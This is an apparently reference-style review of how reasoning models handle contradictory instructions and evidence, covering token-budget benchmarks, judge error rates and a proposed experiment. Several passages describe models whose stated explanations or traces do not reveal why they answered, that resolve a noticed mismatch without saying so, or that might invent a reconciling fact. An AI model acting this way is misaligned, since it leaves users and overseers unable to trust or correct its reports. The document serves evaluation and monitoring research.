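The trace doesn't always show why a model took one side. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models factual questions along with documents containing wrong answers. In one condition, the model saw its earlier answer and then a source that contradicted it. In another, the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

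In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question in the two conditions. Jeripity Venkata measured how similar the two explanations were on a scale where unrelated explanations scored 0.140. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, almost as high as the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. In one case, the document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim once and rejected it once, with the same stated confidence.

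Jeripity Venkata concludes that people monitoring a model shouldn't rely on its stated argument. But the two conditions gave different instructions, so a model could reasonably recall the same facts and reach different answers. The comparison also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be the words that explain the choice. The result gives good reason to distrust an explanation that only lists facts, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

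In the models that exposed both, reasoning traces changed somewhat more than the explanations shown to users, with a similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.787. Most of that difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations clearly changed when its answer did. Jeripity Venkata read five pairs of GPT-4o's explanations, which cited specific facts in the first condition and expressed uncertainty in the second.

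Sometimes a model's reasoning trace clearly shows a conflict that the model can't resolve. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes training traces that alternate between two answers, which the company calls answer thrashing. In one, the model repeatedly calculated that the answer to a math problem was 24 but kept writing 48, because its training had wrongly rewarded 48. More reasoning used tokens without removing that cause.

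### The cost of trying to reconcile instructions

Contradictory instructions can use up reasoning even when the model never mentions them. According to the unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki, OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5 prompting guide* that the model spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile conflicting instructions instead of picking one at random. In the guide's example, a medical assistant is told never to schedule an appointment without the patient's explicit consent, but also to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The Decoder also reported that, according to OpenAI, contradictory prompts can disrupt GPT-5's reasoning because the model follows instructions very literally.

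OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* lists conflicting guidance among the usual causes of overthinking, along with too much reasoning effort and no clear definition of when the task is finished. It also describes a rare fault in which GPT-5 calls a tool and then outputs a long string of repeated nonsense. OpenAI says it always traced this fault to a contradiction between sections of the prompt.

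OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) describes a similar problem in an event-planning agent. The agent was told to be concise but to err on the side of completeness, and to avoid asking for clarification but to pause and ask when key details were missing. It alternated between writing long essays and refusing to propose a plan without more information. OpenAI's remedy was to have GPT-5.1 find the contradictory lines and suggest small edits, such as asking for short answers to simple questions and detailed ones for complex events. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that works instead of carrying over every old instruction.

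OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to state each instruction once, but doesn't warn about contradictory prompts. In a sample of internal tests, shorter system prompts used 41% to 66% fewer tokens and raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%. Those results came from removing repetition and simplifying tool descriptions, so they don't measure the effect of a contradiction.

OpenAI's advice comes from experience with its own models, and none of these guides gives the number of tokens a contradiction uses. The cost could still matter if a developer sends the same prompt with every request. If reconciling two instructions took an extra 1,000 tokens each time, a million requests to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost another $40,000. Correcting the prompt once would remove that cost, and OpenAI offers developers a Prompt Optimizer that looks for contradictions.

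### Longer traces and unsuccessful explanations

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions unanswerable by removing a necessary fact. Reasoning models wrote much longer responses to these questions than to complete ones, while ordinary models identified the problem in far fewer tokens. The reasoning models often noted early in the trace that something might be missing, but carried on. As with a contradiction, a model can either report the problem or keep looking for an answer.

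Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, studied apparent contradictions that a further fact could explain. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" are consistent if she buys it for her colleagues. The researchers asked thirteen models to explain 195 such pairs, and another model judged whether each explanation made the second statement follow without contradicting the first.

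All 13 models succeeded more often when they reasoned first. Qwen3.5-4B's success rate rose from 13% to 41%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 62.1% to 62.6%. But among the explanations written with reasoning, outputs twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, after adjusting for the model and for how contradictory people had found each pair. If the shorter output had a 50% chance of success, the longer one would have about a 36% chance.

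This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that stopping sooner would help. Some pairs may have been harder for the models than the human ratings suggested, and harder pairs would produce both longer traces and more failures. The judge's verdicts also agreed only moderately with those of two human readers, who agreed only slightly better with each other.

Chan and colleagues tested only whether an explanation made the statements compatible, so an explanation that passed may still be untrue. A missing $180 taxi receipt would reconcile the expense report, but the employee may never have taken a taxi. Such an explanation is useful as something to check, but a model that presented it as fact would be inventing evidence to hide the contradiction.

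### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out a chain of command that OpenAI's models should follow, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's instructions and the developer's outrank the user's. When instructions of equal authority contradict each other, the one in the later message normally replaces the earlier one. These rules settle many conflicts, but they don't determine which of two opposing roles a model should follow when both appear in the same message. OpenAI also asks models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

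Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should generally follow the more cautious of two conflicting instructions from an operator, the business that deploys the model. Claude may report that it can't see how to do a task as specified, but it should not pass off a weaker result as its best work. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can cause long delays, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it continues with other work, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. For the expense report, it could finish the hotel check while it waited for the employee to explain the total.

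To make GPT-5 less deferential, OpenAI suggests that developers instruct it never to hand a task back because of uncertainty. The model should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterwards. This works well for a draft that the user can correct, but badly for a payment, because the user learns of the problem only after the money has been sent.

OpenAI is clearer about when GPT-5.6 should ask before acting. Under its sample policy, the model may make local changes without asking but must get confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and changes to outside systems. OpenAI also advises developers to tell the model which ambiguities it should ask about. It says GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and suggests letting the model make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

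### Contradictions under time pressure

None of these experiments varied the token budget or the deadline for a model that had already recognised a contradiction, so they do not show whether a model with fewer tokens or less time is more likely to resolve the contradiction without saying so. Islam and colleagues gave different token limits to different kinds of model, and Chan and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, but their prompts pointed out the contradiction and asked for an explanation.

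A deadline could make a model either more or less likely to disclose a contradiction it has noticed. Models sometimes cut their reasoning short under a deadline, which could leave a mismatch noted in the trace but absent from the answer. But a warning takes only a sentence, while a repair may take thousands of tokens, so a model short of time has more reason to disclose the problem without fixing it.

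A direct test would give a model the same expense report at several reasoning budgets and use the trace to find the runs in which it noticed the mismatch between the items and the stated total. Comparing disclosure rates in only those runs would avoid counting a failure to notice as a failure to disclose. But a smaller budget would also change which runs were included, since a model with less room to reason might notice only the most obvious mismatches. Researchers could reduce that problem by starting every run from the same prefix, in which the model has just written that the items add up to $1,240 and the stated total is $1,420, and varying only the remaining budget.

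## How budgets and unresolved contradictions are evaluated

An experiment that varies a model's budget needs a way to score answers produced with different amounts of reasoning. It also needs a reliable count of the contradictions those answers leave unresolved, which is harder to get.

### Accuracy against cost

Researchers usually run a system at several budgets and plot its accuracy against its average cost per question. One system dominates another if it is more accurate at no greater cost, or cheaper and at least as accurate. The systems that no other system dominates form the frontier. The best choice for a user is on the frontier and depends on how much a right answer is worth to them.

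First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, published results on ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs on Astra but uses much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none for about $2,000, so both of the others dominate it. Neither Astra nor ProofCouncil dominates the other, because Astra cost less and ProofCouncil solved more. Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each, and ProofCouncil's two additional solutions cost another $926 each. With only ten problems, the difference of two could be luck.

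Average token use can hide large differences between questions. A system that uses 500 tokens on each of nine questions and 50,000 on the tenth averages 5,450 per question, the same as a system that uses 5,450 on every question. Under a cap of 10,000 tokens per question, only the first system would fail to finish an answer.

### Overthinking-adjusted accuracy

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, propose a measure that applies a limit to each question separately. Overthinking-adjusted accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than *t* thinking tokens:

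OAA(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *cᵢ* · 1(*τᵢ* < *t*).

Here *n* is the number of questions, *cᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *τᵢ* is the number of thinking tokens. The last factor is 1 if the model stayed under the limit and 0 otherwise. To avoid depending on one limit, the researchers average OAA over every limit from 0 to a maximum, *t*max. This gives the area under the curve, which simplifies to

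AUC = (1/*n*) Σ *cᵢ* · max(0, 1 − *τᵢ*/*t*max).

A correct answer scores 1 if the model did no thinking and 0.5 if it used half of *t*max. A wrong answer scores 0, whatever its length.

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and always uses 200 thinking tokens, while model B answers 90% correctly and always uses 1,200.

| Limit (tokens) | OAA, model A | OAA, model B | Area up to the limit, model A | Area up to the limit, model B |
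|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 0% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 90% | 72.0% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 90% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 90% | 79.0% | 83.3% |

B scores higher than A at any limit above 1,200 tokens, but A has the larger area until *t*max reaches 9,200. B is therefore the better choice for a user with a firm limit of 2,000 tokens, even though A's area up to 2,000 is twice B's. Using the area to compare them assumes that all limits up to *t*max are equally likely, including the short ones at which B scores nothing.

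If no trace is longer than *t*max, the measure deducts 1/*t*max of a right answer's value for each thinking token used to reach it. Aggarwal and colleagues set *t*max to 1,000 tokens, which cost $0.02 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. At that price, this setting suits a user who values a right answer at $0.02. A user who values one at $0.50 would need a *t*max of 25,000. Even with *t*max adjusted this way, the measure differs from the value of computation because it deducts nothing for tokens that lead to a wrong answer.

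The measure can also underrate a model that software could interrupt. If the model answers correctly after 3,000 tokens, that counts as a failure at a limit of 2,000, even though the model might have answered correctly if the software had stopped it at 2,000.

In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues used the area to rank methods of shortening a model's reasoning when no method beat the rest on both accuracy and length. Their best version of Qwen3-8B averaged 68.7% accuracy with 5,918 tokens, compared with 69.9% and 8,295 tokens for the original. They report that the area rose from 71.6 to 76.6, but the formula in their paper can't produce these values because it never gives an area higher than the accuracy. The shorter responses and the small loss of accuracy are safer evidence than the ranking.

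### Testing for too much and too little reasoning

OptimalThinkingBench measures the area on easy questions and ordinary accuracy on hard ones. Aggarwal and colleagues created most of the easy questions by having Meta's Llama-4-Maverick write questions and answers in 72 subjects. The model then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only those where all eight answers matched the original. This left 1,327 questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The researchers also added 133 easy mathematics problems.

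The hard part includes only types of task on which a small model with reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B, beat a much larger one without it, Qwen3-235B, by more than ten percentage points. This gave 550 puzzles of 11 types, plus 60 competition mathematics problems. Models could use as many tokens as they needed.

The overall score combines the area on easy questions, *A*, with the accuracy on hard ones, *H*:

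*F* = 2*AH* / (*A* + *H*).

This average is closer to the lower of the two scores. Llama-4-Maverick scored 95.7 on the easy part and 16.3 on the hard part, which gives 27.9 overall. A simple average would give 56.

| Model | Thinking tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, easy questions | Area, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
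| gpt-oss-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 0 | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |

None of the 33 models did well on both parts. The researchers also tried routers, special prompts and different training rewards, but these often improved one part and worsened the other. The results date from October 2025 and predate all current Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

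The low score for Qwen3-235B with thinking depends heavily on *t*max. Thinking nearly tripled the model's accuracy on hard questions but lowered its overall score, because the model typically used more than 1,000 tokens on easy ones. If *t*max were 10,000 and no trace were longer than that, its area would be about 82 and its overall score about 66. A user who pays little for tokens would find the overall score at 10,000 more useful.

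The benchmark counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking, so it leaves out reasoning in the visible answer. It also can't show whether a model that thinks less misses contradictions. The filter probably removes questions that look simple but contain a contradiction, since the eight answers to such a question would tend to differ.

### A score needs its budget beside it

Accuracy depends even more on the budget when models rarely succeed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours, whichever comes first. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5,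 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. If the scores of 2 and 5 were reported without their budgets, they could look like results from two different models.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the cost of each success. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four, at $154 to $249. No solution to the other three cost less than $363. These figures give a rough estimate of the score under a lower cost limit, assuming Astra would have worked the same way.

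| Limit per attempt | Expected number solved out of 68 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.33 |
| $200 | 1.17 |
| $300 | 2.00 |

Evaluation software can miscalculate how much of its budget a model has spent. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. But the software had shown Astra the wrong remaining budget during the attempts, and the correct figure might have changed how it used its tokens. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the whole run at roughly $20,000, which fits the intended limit of $300 per attempt. At Astra's actual prices, the 65 unsuccessful attempts alone would have cost at least $35,000.

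It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. A related test, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), allows one million output tokens per attempt, which would cost $20 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A token limit allows more spending on an expensive model, while under a dollar limit a price change can alter a model's score.

Scores also need a date, because solutions to the problems may enter later models' training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Fair comparisons with later models will have to leave out the problems already solved.

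### Rubrics for unresolved contradictions

Rubrics for counting contradictions differ in whether they cover the reasoning trace, the final answer or the link between them. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) covers the trace. It tests how well models explain evidence, for example by diagnosing a patient. A language model splits each trace into steps, and gpt-oss-120b scores the steps or the whole trace on 13 features, including unresolved contradictions, backtracking, expressed uncertainty and whether the right explanation is still under consideration. Scoring backtracking separately helps to distinguish a trace that revisits a mistake from one that leaves it in place.

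In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning trace, but not whether the answer is correct. A judge model goes through six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits.

| Subtype | What the judge looks for | Example with the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | Text that doesn't address the question | The trace only restates the request |
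| Contradictory reasoning | Arguments for incompatible conclusions | The trace argues that the total is right and that it is wrong |
| Apparent confusion | Incoherent text that reaches no conclusion | The trace lists unrelated figures |
| Reasoning reversal | A conclusion that the answer contradicts | The trace settles on $1,240 and the answer is $1,420 |
| Reasoning abandonment | A specific concern that the answer ignores | The trace notes the mismatch and the answer approves $1,420 without comment |
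| Perfunctory reasoning | Too little reasoning to have produced the answer | The trace says "looks fine" and the answer gives a detailed approval |

Reasoning abandonment is the closest match to silent resolution, but the fixed order affects the counts. If a trace contains arguments both ways about the total and the answer then does not address the problem, the judge records only contradictory reasoning.

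Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, examine only the final answer. They count a logical contradiction when the answer makes incompatible claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, and doesn't resolve them. For example, an answer that gives the cost of a trip as both $1,240 and $1,420 contains a contradiction. Reporting that the stated total differs from the sum of the items doesn't count, because the answer accurately describes two separate figures. The definition also excludes an answer that approves $1,420 without comment, because it contains only one figure. A low contradiction rate by this definition could therefore mean that a model resolves conflicts without mentioning them.

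Researchers can also detect contradictions without a judge by asking linked questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to one. With thinking turned off, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs when the researchers read the probabilities from its first output token. When they asked it to state its probabilities instead, it accepted both or rejected both in only 57 pairs. This method needs no answer key, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflict, and the result depends on how researchers extract the probabilities.

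### Errors by model judges

Santano tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge on 60 labelled transcripts, many of which she had edited to introduce an inconsistency. Overall, 96% of its flags were correct, and it found 71% of the inconsistencies. But it correctly labelled none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning, and it found only 62% of the cases of reasoning abandonment. Santano had used the same transcripts to choose the judge, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

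Wang and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 responses. One judge, Hy3, was right 98.7% of the time when it flagged working that had leaked into the answer, but only 48.8% of the time when it flagged a contradiction. It also missed 30% of the contradictions that people had found. Wang and colleagues chose a different judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, partly because it was the best at identifying contradictions when it could see the images.

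If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its count. Suppose it flags a share *r* of the answers that contain a contradiction and a share *f* of those that don't. If the true rate of contradictions is *p*, the share it flags is

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *r* at 0.70 and *f* at 0.05, the judge flags 6.3% of answers when the true rate is 2%, and 24.5% when it is 30%. It therefore overestimates the rate when contradictions are rare and underestimates it when they are common. It also shrinks differences between budgets, so a 20-point gap would appear as 13 points.

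The correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every budget, which is unlikely if the judge reads traces of different lengths. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of steps, a consistent trace of 10 steps has a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and one of 100 steps has a 63% chance. Longer reasoning could seem to cause contradictions when it only gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. Researchers should have people label a sample of traces at each budget and estimate *r* and *f* for each budget separately.

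### What a visible trace can show

Even a perfect judge can evaluate only the text it receives. Salimi and colleagues treat traces as text the model writes, not as a faithful record of its internal computation. A model may therefore detect a mismatch without including it in the trace. Santano cites earlier research in which monitoring reasoning models' traces revealed fewer than 20% of the cases where the models had used a hint.

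The judge may not have the full trace. In Santano's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and GPT-5.4 returned no trace because it does no reasoning by default. Gemini had the highest rate of inconsistency, at 26% on one set of multiple-choice questions. A summary can leave out the step that connects the reasoning to the answer, so summarizing may have caused some of those inconsistencies.

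To study how a model handles contradictions it knows about, researchers need to confirm that the model has noticed the contradiction before they measure its answer, and the check must not influence that answer. Asking the model directly can point out the contradiction to it.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment described here is this reference's own proposal. It tests how a model's remaining budget affects what it does with a contradiction it has already recognised. The materials are 400 documents such as expense reports, each in one version with a mismatch and another in which the figures agree. The model answers two questions about each version, which creates three conditions:

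- **Relevant contradiction:** the report contains the mismatch, and the question is how much the company owes.
- **Irrelevant contradiction:** the report contains the mismatch, and the question is whether the employee paid the hotel in March.
- **No contradiction:** the figures agree, and the model answers both questions.

Half of the documents come with receipts that show the correct total. For the other half, the right answer to the relevant question is that the report doesn't determine the amount.

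The experiment has four steps:

1. The model starts work on each document. The software saves a prefix that ends just after the model has compared the total with the items.
2. The software makes ten copies of the prefix and asks in each whether the figures agree. The researchers keep the document only if at least nine replies are correct for both versions, and then discard the copies.
3. The model continues from the saved prefix with 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 more tokens.
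4. The researchers score each answer and record its cost.

Starting every budget from the same prefix requires an open-weight model, because the software has to save and continue the trace. With a closed model, researchers could describe the mismatch in the prompt and vary the effort setting, but that would test how the model handles a contradiction someone else had pointed out.

Each answer gets separate scores, because a single combined score could hide a failure on one of them:

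- **Correctness:** a program compares the answer with the key.
- **Disclosure:** the answer states that the total and the items disagree. A model judge checks every answer, and people check a sample at each budget. Warnings about documents without a mismatch count as false alarms.
- **Containment:** the researchers subtract accuracy on the irrelevant question with the mismatch from accuracy on the same question without it. A gap of zero means that the contradiction did no measurable harm.
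- **Cost:** the total includes tokens, tool calls and waiting time, at stated prices.

Two versions, two questions and four budgets make 16 combinations, or 6,400 answers if 400 documents pass the recognition check. The continuations would use at most 68 million tokens, or $1,360 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. With 400 answers in each combination, the margin of error for a difference between two disclosure rates would be at most about seven percentage points.

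| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| The mismatch lowers accuracy on the irrelevant question | Models should repair contradictions or stop, because containment fails |
| The mismatch leaves accuracy on the irrelevant question unchanged at every budget | Models can safely set some contradictions aside, as Harman argued people can |
| With receipts available, a larger budget improves answers to the relevant question by more than it costs | Models should repair contradictions that affect the answer |
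| A larger budget brings little improvement, even with receipts | Models should disclose the contradiction and stop there |
| Disclosure falls as the budget shrinks | Short budgets cause silence, so systems should reserve tokens for a warning |
| Disclosure rises as the budget shrinks | Models short of tokens report problems they can't afford to fix |
| Disclosure stays low at every budget | Silence comes from training or instructions, and more reasoning won't fix it |

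To claim that the mismatch makes no difference, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Otherwise, the experiment may have been too small to detect any harm.
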